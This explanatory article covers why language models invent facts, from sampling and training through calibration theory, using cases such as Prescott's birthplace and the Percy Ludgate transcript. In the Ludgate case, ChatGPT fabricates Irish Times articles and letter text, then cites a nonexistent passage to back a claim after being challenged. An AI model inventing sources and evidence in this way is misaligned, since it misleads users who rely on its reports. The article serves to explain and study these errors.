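# How to tell whether a language model has recalled or invented an answer

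## How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. If a user asks where the mathematician Alan Turing died, an assistant will usually give the right answer, which is Wilmslow, in Cheshire. If the user asks the same about an obscure researcher, the assistant may name a town just as confidently, even if no text in the model's training data recorded the death.

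The answer about Turing is a *recalled answer*. The model gives it because it learnt that particular claim from its training text and stored it in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The answer about the researcher is an *invented answer*, because the model had learnt no such claim and produced plausible content instead. The model produces both answers by the same procedure, which is a large part of why they are hard to tell apart.

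### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Models handle text as tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare name breaks into several. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) had the open model Llama 2 7B complete a sentence about a Byzantine emperor, "Nikephoros III Botaneiates passed away in". The next token was "Constantin", the first part of "Constantinople".

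Given the prompt "Alan Turing died in", the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In a made-up example, "1954" might get 0.45, the first fragment of "Wilmslow" 0.20, "his" (as in "his home") 0.15, and all other tokens together 0.20. The year and the town are both likely because the model predicts how a text continues, and texts about Turing continue in both ways. If the prompt is the question "Where did Alan Turing die?", the probability shifts towards places.

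A program then picks one token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. In the textbook example that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give for the prompt "So long and thanks for", the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that", so sampling would produce "all" in about 44 runs out of 100 and something else in the other 56. Repeated questions can therefore get different answers from an unchanged model. Developers adjust the spread with a setting called temperature, one of several that Machine Learning Mastery's *How LLMs Choose Their Words* explains. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of the token is

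$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at $T = 1$, they have about 0.94 and 0.06 at $T = 0.5$, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at $T = 2$.

The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is the likely first token, and once it is in the text, "Darwin" becomes the likely second. The same step can carry an error forward. Suppose sampling picks "London" after "Alan Turing died in". The model then computes its probabilities for a text in which Turing died in London, so details that fit London become likely. No step in this loop compares the sentence with a record of Turing's death. Many current assistants write out intermediate reasoning or search the web before they answer. This adds text to the input, but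 the model still produces its answer token by token.

### Facts in the weights

Pretraining sets the model's weights. A training program runs the model over a very large body of text and, after each prediction, changes the weights slightly so that the token that came next in the text would have received a higher probability. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the text reads "Turing died in Wilmslow" and the model gave "Wilmslow" a probability of 0.01, the error is 4.6, compared with 0.7 if the probability had been 0.5. Many texts mention where Turing died, so many small changes raise the probability of the right answer. If someone's death appears in only one obituary, there is only one such change, or a handful if the training program goes over the text more than once.

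Most research on where these associations are stored points to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which transform the internal representation of each token. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews the experiments that read or edited facts in these layers, and rates the evidence as strong. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case. The tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" together activate a feature, a direction in the model's internal space, that stands for the basketball player. The layer's outgoing weights connect that feature to others, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player", and add them to the representation. Similarly, a feature for Alan Turing would add "mathematician" and perhaps "Wilmslow". In a real model, facts are spread over many weights that also serve other purposes.

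The weights store only the association, with no separate record of the document a claim came from. If a reference work and a careless web page both made a claim, it leaves one blended trace. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, describe models as often "oblivious to the source(s)" of what they learnt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cite Pretrain* that a model can even answer a question correctly but make up the citation. Both groups got models to name their sources, but only by adding document identifiers to the training text and training the models to use them.

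Even when a fact is in the training text, the model may not be able to reproduce it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on entities from Wikipedia, a standard part of training data, and the models recalled roughly half of them. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones retain more, but a model can still invent an answer about something its training text stated plainly.

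### Post-training and the tone of answers

After pretraining alone, a model continues text but doesn't consistently answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on questions and commands paired with suitable responses. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, people or other models score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

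Much of what post-training changes is the style of a model's answers. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* shows how Tülu 3 405B, an open post-trained model, responds to the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model replies with a complete statement that names George W. Bush and gives the exact start and end dates of his two terms. That reply is helpful and correct. But the model learnt its form (a full sentence, a direct claim, a supporting detail or two) from thousands of examples on all sorts of subjects, and it can produce that form whether or not it has the fact. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes models as using the same fluent register for questions they can answer and questions they cannot. That is a generalisation, since post-training can also teach assistants to hedge or decline,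 and they sometimes do. Still, an assured tone is the default, and it is weak evidence of where the content came from.

### Recalled or invented, true or false

An answer can be recalled or invented, and either kind can be true or false, which gives four combinations. The two Swedish botanists in the table below are imaginary, and the model's training text contains nothing about either botanist's death.

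| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Recalled** | "Alan Turing died in Wilmslow." | "Harry Houdini died on stage, in his water torture cell." |
| **Invented** | "The first botanist died in Stockholm." She did. | "The second botanist died in Stockholm." He died in Lund. |

Houdini died in a Detroit hospital in 1926. The story that he died in a tank owes much to a 1953 film, and a model that learnt it from texts repeating the story would be wrong even though it reproduced its training data accurately. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list this cause of error as "garbage in, garbage out" and add that post-training reduces some common misconceptions. A model is thus less likely to repeat a much-debunked legend like Houdini's than a wrong town in a minor biography that nobody has corrected.

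The model produces both answers about the botanists in the same way. Each time, it uses the Swedish name and gives a large Swedish city that often follows the words "died in". One answer is true and the other false only because of where each botanist died.

Lucky answers are common enough to have misled researchers. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) was an early test of facts in language models. On its set of 765 places of death, the best model, a version of Google's BERT, ranked the right place first in 14% of cases. It scored high enough on some other kinds of fact to suggest that such models might serve as stores of knowledge. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021), Cao, Lin and colleagues hid the person's name from BERT, leaving prompts such as "[blank] was born in [blank]". For more than half of the types of fact they tried, BERT's distribution of answers correlated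 strongly with the one it gave when it had the names. They also built a new test in which all answers were equally frequent, so that favouring popular ones didn't help. Average precision fell from 30% to 16%, which showed that a good part of the earlier success had come from guessing popular answers.

Saynova and colleagues tried to sort completions by origin. They used eight wordings for prompts about death, including "died in", "passed away at" and "succumbed at". They counted a completion as exact recall only if it was correct, ranked among the model's top three for at least five wordings, could not be explained by an obvious cue in the name or phrasing, and concerned a subject whose Wikipedia readership was high enough to make memorisation likely. They then re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had used to study recall because GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, completed them correctly.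 By their criteria, 478 looked like exact recall and 510 like the product of shallow cues. They acknowledge that their filters miss some cues, so the split is approximate. Much larger models will recall a bigger share, but they can also give correct answers without recalling them.

Researchers also wrote prompts about people they had made up. GPT-2 XL completed "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" with "Ukraine". It gave the same country under six different wordings, even though it cannot have recalled the citizenship of someone who doesn't exist.

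The wording of a single answer doesn't show which of the four kinds it is. "She died in Stockholm" is the same sentence in every case. A reader can check whether it is true in an obituary or a parish register, without access to the model. Checking whether the model recalled it requires searching the training text for the claim, or looking inside the model for signs that it recognises the name, but neither method establishes where the woman died.

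Even a failed check does not show whether the model recalled or invented the answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong response need not be a random guess, and that a program that compares answers with a reference list may reject a valid answer because the list lacks that form of it. If the list contains only "Wilmslow", the program would mark "Cheshire" as an error, although Wilmslow is in Cheshire.

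### The word "hallucination"

*Hallucination* here means a false statement that a model presents as fact, whatever its cause. Kalai and colleagues use the word in much the same way, for plausible falsehoods, but mention that it is also commonly defined as output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Our definition covers the right-hand column of the table, including the Houdini legend, while the other covers the bottom row, including the true statement that the botanist died in Stockholm.

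The rival definition is closer to what the word once suggested. In September 2025, Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, complained that "hallucination" had first meant claims made up out of nothing but had come to mean any error, which left the word nearly worthless. In December 2024, Willison himself had used the word when Google's AI overview presented a nonexistent sequel to the Disney film *Encanto* as real. The overview had drawn on a fan fiction wiki. Readers objected to the term, and Willison agreed that this was not the classic kind of hallucination, in which the false content comes from the model's weights.

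Others dislike the word because it likens a program to a person with disturbed perception. Psychologists use "confabulation" for filling gaps in memory without intent to deceive. That describes invented answers better, but it is still a term from human psychology. In 2024 the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. On their view, even a model's true statements are true by accident. This fits the example of the lucky botanist well but the Turing example less well, since the model gives Wilmslow because that answer appeared in many texts, most of them reliable on this point.

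### Calibration, abstention and AUROC

Researchers who want to catch invented answers usually start from a measure of confidence. One measure is the *token probability*, which the model computes in any case. Another is the *stated confidence*, which the model gives in words or as a percentage when asked, and which can differ from the token probability.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence and 70 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, which show that on multiple-choice questions the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

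Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to London as the place of death for each of 1,000 obscure Britons, and 200 of them did die there. The model is perfectly calibrated on these predictions. But if it must name one place for each person and London is always its best guess, it will be wrong 800 times.

A model can avoid giving a wrong answer by *abstaining*, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. A more cautious version abstains on 30 of them and gets 55 right and 15 wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it attempts is higher, at 79% instead of 60%, but it gives five fewer correct answers, so a test that counts only correct answers will rank it below the first version.

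To abstain on the right questions, a model needs a signal that separates its good answers from its bad ones. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a signal does this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

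AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1.0 but very poor calibration. AUROC also measures how well the scores separate true answers from false ones, regardless of whether the model recalled or invented them. A signal that identified invented answers perfectly could still score below 1.0, because it would rate the Houdini legend as good, though it is false, and the first botanist's Stockholm as bad, though it is true.

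## GPT-3 and ChatGPT on Alan Turing and lesser-known people

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in June 2020. The model had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 500 billion words of text, according to a lecture that the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge gave for The Alan Turing Institute (2023). GPT-3 continued whatever text a user typed. In November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chat interface to a post-trained successor of GPT-3, and many early users asked it about the subjects they knew best, often themselves. Most of their reports are anecdotes in which someone asked a single model one or two questions. But these users could usually tell which details were wrong, which is hard to do when reading about a stranger's life.

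### Turing and Prescott

Encyclopedias tend to give the place and date of Alan Turing's death in the first line of his entry. *TinyHelen's First Curriculum* (2025), a paper on training tiny models on simplified English, reprints one such entry, which opens with his name and then "London, 23 June 1912 – Wilmslow, Cheshire, 7 June 1954" in brackets. Thousands of entries on other people use the same layout, and a model learns the layout much more thoroughly than most of the individual entries. If a user asks where an obscure researcher died, the layout still makes a town name likely, and some town will have the highest probability.

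In a 2022 article on the limits of GPT-3, Sobieszek and Price gave the model the words "John Prescott was born", and it continued with "in Hull on June 8th 1941". Prescott, Britain's deputy prime minister from 1997 to 2007, was born in Prestatyn, in north Wales, on 31 May 1938. He had studied in Hull and represented Hull East in Parliament for forty years, so his name probably occurs near "Hull" far more often than near "Prestatyn", which would explain why the model chose Hull. The date was three years and eight days late, close enough to look right for a politician of his generation.

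In January 2023 the programmer Chris Greening repeated the test for his site, atomic14, using ChatGPT and four versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered at the time. The largest version, davinci, gave the correct answer. The smaller ones, curie, babbage and ada, each made up an answer in the same form. ChatGPT gave the right date and place and added several lines about Prescott's career. Greening's post was about how readily people accept claims without checking them, and he realised that he had done this with ChatGPT's extra lines.

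Whether a model recalls Prescott's birthplace or invents one depends on the model and, with sampling, may also depend on the run. Sobieszek and Price themselves warn against concluding much from a single continuation.

### Why compression favours plausible answers

Sobieszek and Price use the Hull completion to argue that training makes a model like GPT-3 plausible rather than truthful. They reason that no network could store a separate probability for every possible text, because GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more sequences of 18 tokens than there are atoms in the universe. Training therefore has to compress, so the weights keep regularities that help to predict many texts at once but lose some of the detail.

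A rule of grammar or a programming convention takes little space in a model's weights and applies to sentences and programs that never appeared in the training text. Facts about individuals have to be stored separately. No rule about politicians, Welsh towns or the 1930s yields Prestatyn as John Prescott's birthplace, so the model can recall it only if its weights hold that particular fact. Otherwise, the model can still follow the general pattern that a biography gives a place and date of birth, and that the place usually has some connection with the person. Hull, which Prescott represented in Parliament, is therefore a plausible wrong answer.

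GPT-3's training text mixed factual writing with novels, mistakes and speculation about what might have happened. Sobieszek and Price also conclude that nothing inside a text reliably marks it as a description of the actual world, since even a detective story can contain the claim that its events are true. Adding "answer truthfully" to a prompt therefore can't restrict the model to facts. They doubt that training on factual text alone would solve the problem, because individual facts would be as hard to compress as before. The model might stop making its wilder errors but still make the ones that are harder to notice.

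Readers may find it hard to notice when a language model invents a detail. In experiments from 1981, more than half of the participants answered "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although most knew the story was about Noah. People tend to miss a wrong name if it is close in meaning to the right one. A model that has lost a detail in compression makes the same kind of substitution, such as one town for another or one year for a neighbouring year.

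This account explains the form of the Hull error well, but not why davinci and ChatGPT came up with Prestatyn. To predict which details lossy compression keeps, we need to know how often each fact occurs in the training text. The claim about truth also looks too strong. Encyclopedia entries read differently from detective stories, and a model that predicts both well must have picked up some of the difference. Sobieszek and Price were also writing about a model that only continued text. Developers have since used post-training to reward correct answers, and many assistants can search the web.

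### Invented biographies

Michael Wooldridge once asked an early language model, possibly GPT-3, who Michael Wooldridge was. It described a BBC broadcaster and an Australian health minister of the same name, then summarised his own career but incorrectly said he had started his first degree at Cambridge. In his lecture for The Alan Turing Institute, he attributed the error to the thousands of biographies of Oxford and Cambridge professors in the training text, where such a start is common. He added that a reader might have wondered about the University of Uzbekistan, but Cambridge was too plausible for anyone to question.

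A columnist for the British magazine Prospect, who has only a bachelor's degree, repeatedly asked ChatGPT for their own biography. ChatGPT usually included a master's degree from Harvard and sometimes a PhD from MIT, two universities where the columnist had taught. When friends tried the same thing, it credited them with prizes they had never won. It called several computer scientists Nobel laureates, although there is no Nobel Prize in computer science, and gave almost everyone a spouse and two children. When the columnist challenged the biography of a friend who had recently divorced, ChatGPT replied that it had checked its "records" and found a 2019 blog post announcing the divorce.

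Some of these biographies ended with the early death of a person who was still alive. The columnist attributes this to the many biographies on the web that are obituaries. A model that has learnt their form may add a death because obituaries end with one, and so it may answer "Where did this person die?" even when the person is alive.

Language models often mix invented details with true ones. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) describes asking ChatGPT who he was and getting a list of six books under his name. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one didn't seem to exist, and two were books by other people with their titles altered. All six appeared in the same convincing format, so a reader who looked up one of the correct entries would have had no reason to suspect the rest.

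Newer systems still made mistakes about marriages. In *Down the AI-sle*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Al-Sibai reports that Google's Gemini confidently named "Ahmad Durak Sibai" as the husband of an unmarried journalist. The surname looks like the source of the answer, much as a Swedish-sounding name can lead a model to answer "Stockholm". A question about a person's husband also presupposes that the person has one, and Gemini answered without correcting that assumption.

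### Twelve questions about Percy Ludgate

The most thorough of these early checks is in *ChatGPT's Astonishing Fabrications about Percy Ludgate* (Coghlan, Randell and O'Boyle, 2023). Percy Ludgate (1883–1922) was an Irish accountant who designed a mechanical computer and published only two papers. He was a good test because few facts about him survive and historians of computing have researched them carefully. The transcript, from April 2023, contains twelve questions. Randell (2023) put the share of fake facts in the replies at 48%, though any such figure depends on how one divides a paragraph into facts.

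ChatGPT's first reply gave the right years for Ludgate's birth and death. It also described him as a civil engineer with an engineering degree from University College Cork, whose machine was inspired by an article about Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of mechanical computers. Ludgate never went to university, and he wrote in 1909 that he had finished his first design before he learnt of Babbage's work.

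The authors then asked for evidence. ChatGPT withdrew its claim about the degree, but cited an article in *The Irish Times* of 14 October 1922 to support the engineering career. When asked, it supplied the headline, the page number and a full paragraph of text. It did the same for a letter that Ludgate had supposedly written to the paper in March 1915, including a closing line from Cork. Coghlan and his colleagues looked up these two items and three more from the same newspaper, and found nothing about Ludgate in any of the five issues.

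One of those five was a report from December 1924 that Ludgate had died at the age of 46. Earlier in the same conversation, ChatGPT had correctly said that he died in 1922 at 39. Only the wrong answer had a newspaper citation. The earlier text probably helped to produce the wrong answer, because the conversation was by then full of newspaper items about a civil engineer, and a death notice fits naturally in such a list.

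ChatGPT also replied that there was no evidence that Ludgate had worked as an accountant. When the questioner insisted that he had, it apologised and cited as proof a mention of "practical experience in accountancy" in the 1915 letter. The text of the letter it had supplied a few questions earlier mentioned no such experience.

ChatGPT may have recalled some of its errors rather than invented them. It dated Ludgate's interest in computing to 1907, but he had begun his design around 1903. Coghlan and colleagues point out that 1907 is a common mistake on the web, and tentatively trace it to a book by the science writer Mary Mulvihill. Other web pages wrongly claim that he wrote about his machine in 1915, the year of the nonexistent letter. ChatGPT may have learnt both years from such pages and invented the letter to fit 1915, but the transcript alone isn't enough to show whether it did.

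The three authors quote the writer Ted Chiang, who compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is an image format that saves space by discarding detail, and software fills the gaps with something smooth. Sobieszek and Price make a similar argument, but Chiang's comparison also shows that finding the false details requires the original. For Ludgate, that meant going through old newspapers.

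In November 2024 Randell, Coghlan and O'Boyle (2024) tried NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from documents a user supplies. It generated a podcast about Ludgate that they judged very accurate, apart from some slips such as the suggestion that his ideas emerged fully formed. They concluded that language models do well when they have very complete information and go badly wrong when it is scarce. But NotebookLM had text to consult, while ChatGPT in 2023 had to rely on its weights, so the podcast doesn't show that later models remember Ludgate any better.

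### The "yo be real" prompt

A model can also decline to answer. Daniel M. Russell, a computer scientist known for his work at Google, asked GPT-4 for a 500-word biography of himself and found about half of it correct. When he asked again, requesting accuracy and citations, GPT-4 changed many of the "facts" without improving them, and the works it cited often didn't support the claims. Google's chatbot Bard replied that it didn't have enough information about him. Russell found this odd, because he appeared in each of the first 26 results when he searched for his name and profession. Bard wrote biographies only of very well-known people, and even its account of the journalist Kara Swisher contained errors. By declining, Bard avoided inventing details about Russell, but it may well have left out information stored in its weights.

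In June 2022, people argued publicly about whether GPT-3 could hold back in this way. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender had asked it absurd questions, such as what the world record was for walking across the English Channel, and it had answered them earnestly. They took this as a sign that GPT-3 was fluent but hollow. A LessWrong forum user named rictic objected that nobody had told GPT-3 it could reject a question. He wrote a prompt telling it to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and answer questions about things that had actually happened. He then flipped a coin to decide whether each question would be sensible or absurd, and GPT-3 reliably told them apart.

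Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected a simpler explanation, that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. If so, it would also reject unusual questions that made sense. Davis (2022) also noted that people say things like "yo be real" to questions nobody could be expected to answer, so the phrase didn't distinguish nonsense from ignorance. His own prompt asked GPT-3 to give the answer if it knew it, "I don't know" if the question made sense but it didn't know the answer, and "yo be real" if the question was nonsense. He included an example of each, using the name of Abraham Lincoln's barber during his presidency for "I don't know".

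GPT-3 responded "yo be real" to three meaningful questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape painting hangs within a mile of a hot dog stand. It responded "I don't know" to many easy ones, including whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Of the seven questions it did answer, it got five right. It correctly answered that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but it gave the same answer for 7 April. Davis concluded that, on a very small sample, GPT-3 sorted the three kinds of question better than chance but was certainly not reliable.

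Davis also put some of the questions to GPT-3 with rictic's original prompt, which didn't mention "I don't know". GPT-3 now gave wrong answers to the ones it had previously answered with "I don't know". This suggests that it had abstained on questions it could not answer correctly, and that it would invent answers to them if the prompt didn't offer the option of abstaining. But Davis tried only a few questions, and a wrong answer to an easy question can have causes other than a missing fact. Later researchers found more direct evidence by looking inside models for signs of familiarity.

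Other users had mixed results. One found that GPT-3 dismissed two questions as nonsense: who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, and how big the house was where Lysander Spooner, a nineteenth-century American writer, grew up. Both questions are sensible but have obscure answers, so Davis's explanation would predict that GPT-3 would reject them. Another user had the model generate twenty candidates for each answer and keep the most probable. It then replied that there was no record of the size of Spooner's house, which suggests that some of the earlier failures came from unlucky sampling. The method didn't help with Harding's great-grandparents. The same user had got "Amos and Abigail Harding", among other answers, at the default settings, and got "Amos Nevins and Asenath Hoyt" from the twenty candidates. Amos Harding was the name of one of Harding's great-great-grandfathers.

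Even GPT-3 seems to have had a weak sense of the limits of its knowledge, though users had to write the right prompt to see it. Wooldridge writes in the abstract for the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) that today's systems have no such sense. In text, a question is more often followed by an answer than by "I don't know", so a model may answer by default even where an honest speaker would more likely decline.

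### Fame and frequency

The cases so far suggest that models do better on famous people, but they involve different models and different questions. Humphrys Computing's *Generative AI*, a web page on language models, describes a more controlled comparison. It began with a biography that GPT-3.5, a successor of GPT-3, wrote of the 10th Earl of Pembroke. The model did well on Winston Churchill, but its biography of the earl included parts of the lives of the 11th Earl and his son. Many pages mention the Earls of Pembroke together, distinguished only by number.

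The tester then asked GPT-3.5 whom Queen Victoria married and whom the 9th Earl of Pembroke married, repeating each question five times at each of several temperatures. All 15 answers about Victoria named Prince Albert. When asked about the earl, the model produced only garbled text at a temperature of 1.9. It gave 15 readable answers at lower temperatures, and the tester marked them all as false.

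| Temperature | Victoria's husband, correct | Earl's wife, fully correct | Earl's wife, named as Mary FitzWilliam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 5 of 5 | No readable answer | – |
| 1.2 | Not tested | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.7 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The last column matters because the 9th Earl did marry a Mary FitzWilliam, a viscount's daughter, in 1733. GPT-3.5 mostly made her the daughter of the 3rd Earl FitzWilliam and dated the wedding to 1662, before the groom was born, or to 1759, 1777 or 1791, after his death in 1750. These answers are all false as complete sentences, but the name came up more often at lower temperatures, as one would expect if the model had a faint trace of it. A single sentence can combine a recalled name with an invented father and date. At the lowest temperature, three of the five answers were identical, including the date, 16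 June 1791.

In 2025 the tester tried newer systems. ChatGPT still confused the 9th Earl with his father. Anthropic's Claude named the wife correctly but mixed up the earl's son with his grandson. According to Humphrys Computing, Gemini and a Cohere model both made up a lover for the 10th Earl.

Victoria and the earl are only two people, and they differ in more than fame. The earl's title makes him easier to confuse with his relatives. Two groups of researchers studied the effect of fame on a much larger scale in 2023. For each trivia question, Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. For the question about Turing's death, these would be documents that mention both Turing and Wilmslow. Models answered more accurately when there were more of these documents. Since questions about popular subjects might be easier,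 the researchers also removed relevant documents from a training set and trained a model on the rest. Its accuracy on the affected questions fell, which is good evidence that the documents themselves made the difference. The count is still rough, because a page can mention Turing and Wilmslow without saying that he died there.

Mallen and colleagues measured a subject's popularity by the number of views of its Wikipedia page, rather than by its frequency in the training text. Their test, PopQA, consists of questions generated from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Accuracy rose with page views, and larger models improved much less on obscure subjects than on popular ones. Giving a model a passage from Wikipedia helped most with obscure subjects, but could make its answers about famous ones worse if the passage was misleading. These results come from models that are now old,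 and page views only approximate frequency in the training text. Few people may look up a person who is mentioned in many documents, and the training text may not mention someone who has just become famous.

References to academic papers pose a similar problem, since most papers get far fewer mentions than a prime minister. Researchers at Deakin University in Australia had ChatGPT write six literature reviews on three psychiatric conditions. They chose conditions that had been researched to different extents. Depression has an enormous literature, for example, while body dysmorphic disorder is less well understood. Mallett (2025) reports in *Study*, an article on the technology site Tech.co, that 35 of the 176 references (19.9%) were to works that don't exist. Of the 141 real ones, 45.4% contained errors such as a wrong date, wrong page numbers or an invalid DOI (a paper's permanent identifier),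 leaving 77 references (43.8% of the total) that were both real and accurate. These totals combine the three conditions, so they don't show how much worse ChatGPT did on the less familiar topics.

The real references that contained errors resemble the answers about the earl's wife, since both combine a genuine name with wrong details. ChatGPT supplied a DOI for more than 94% of the fabricated references. Mallett reports that 64% of those DOIs led to real papers on unrelated topics, so a reader who checked only that the link worked would have accepted the references that used them.

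## A researcher's birthday and the theory of invented facts

In May 2025, the OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai and his coauthors asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday. The prompt asked for the day and month only if the model knew them. In three attempts the model answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. ChatGPT named the right university but gave the year as 2002 and a title that only partly matched the real one. DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama placed it at MIT in 2007. None of them searched the web. ChatGPT may have recalled part of its answer, as GPT-3.5 apparently did with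 the name of the earl's wife.

*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describes a similar failure with an abbreviation. When asked what "PGGB" stands for, Claude Sonnet 4 suggested "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", among other things. The name fits the letters, but no such body exists.

The birthday is the easiest of these cases to analyse because there are 365 possible answers, leaving out 29 February, and only one is right, which can't be inferred from a person's name or career.

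### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already studied facts of this sort, which they call arbitrary because a reader could not work them out from the rest of the training text. Their example is that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the publication year of *The Shining*, 1977. Systematic facts, by contrast, follow from rules. A model that has learnt how numbers are ordered can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if no document compared the two. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to get such facts wrong.

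Places of death are mostly arbitrary, though a Swedish name makes a Swedish town more likely. Birthdays have even less of a pattern.

Kalai and Vempala assumed ideal conditions in which the training text contains no errors, the world doesn't change, each document states at most one arbitrary fact, and no user asks a misleading question. If a model still produces falsehoods under these conditions, bad training data can't be the only cause. Token-by-token generation isn't the cause either, at least statistically, because any set of probabilities for whole documents can be written as next-token probabilities.

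### The Good-Turing estimate

To work out how often a model will lack a fact, we need to estimate how much the training text leaves out. During the Second World War, Alan Turing found a way to estimate this kind of quantity. I. J. Good, who had worked with him at Bletchley Park, published it in 1953, and statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate. It estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next observation will be something not yet observed. The estimate is the number of things observed exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

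Suppose a small training text mentions birthdays ten times. Four mentions give Albert Einstein's, three give Alan Turing's, and the other three each give the birthday of a different, lesser-known person. Three of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, so the estimated missing mass is 3/10. An eleventh mention from the same kind of text would have about a 30% chance of being about someone who wasn't in the first ten.

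We can see why by removing one of the ten mentions at random and treating it as the new one. If it is one of Einstein's, the other nine still include his birthday. The removed birthday is missing from the other nine only if it was one of the three mentioned once, and the chance of that is 3 in 10.

For training text, this fraction is the *singleton rate*, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate. It is a share of mentions, not people, so the three people in the example who appear only once give a rate of 3/10 rather than 3/5. An ideal learner would remember all five people's birthdays, including those three. The single mentions matter because they indicate how much the text has left out about everyone else.

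Ten mentions are far too few for a reliable estimate. With a million independent mentions, the estimate has at least a 99% chance of falling within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass.

Even a training text that covers much of the web can contain many facts only once, because developers delete duplicate documents before training, and sources such as the minutes of public meetings are full of details that nobody repeats. Kalai and Vempala add that in many kinds of data, the share of items that occur once stays roughly constant as the collection grows, because a larger collection also includes new rare items.

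### Why a calibrated model makes errors

Kalai and Vempala use a version of calibration that applies to the statements a model generates rather than to its confidence in an answer. All statements that the model generates with the same probability form a group. The model is calibrated if each group as a whole is as common in its output as in the kind of text that developers trained it on. Individual statements within a group may be more or less common in that kind of text than in the model's output.

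In the birthday example, suppose the true missing mass is also 30%. A calibrated model can state the birthdays of Einstein, Turing and the other three people in about 70% of its output. The other 30% or so is birthdays that were not in the training text, because that is how often they occur in new text of the same kind. The model has learnt nothing that favours the right date for these people, so it spreads the 30% over all possible dates, and 364 of every 365 such statements are false. Almost 30% of its output is therefore hallucination. It could avoid these errors by repeating only the five birthdays it was trained on, but then it would not be calibrated, because real text also mentions other people.

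The formal result is a lower bound on $h$, the share of a model's statements that are false. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

$$h \ge s - m - \frac{3r}{\varepsilon} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\varepsilon)}{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the singleton rate, $m$ is the miscalibration (from 0 for a calibrated model up to 1), $r$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true to false statements among all plausible ones, and $n$ is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.

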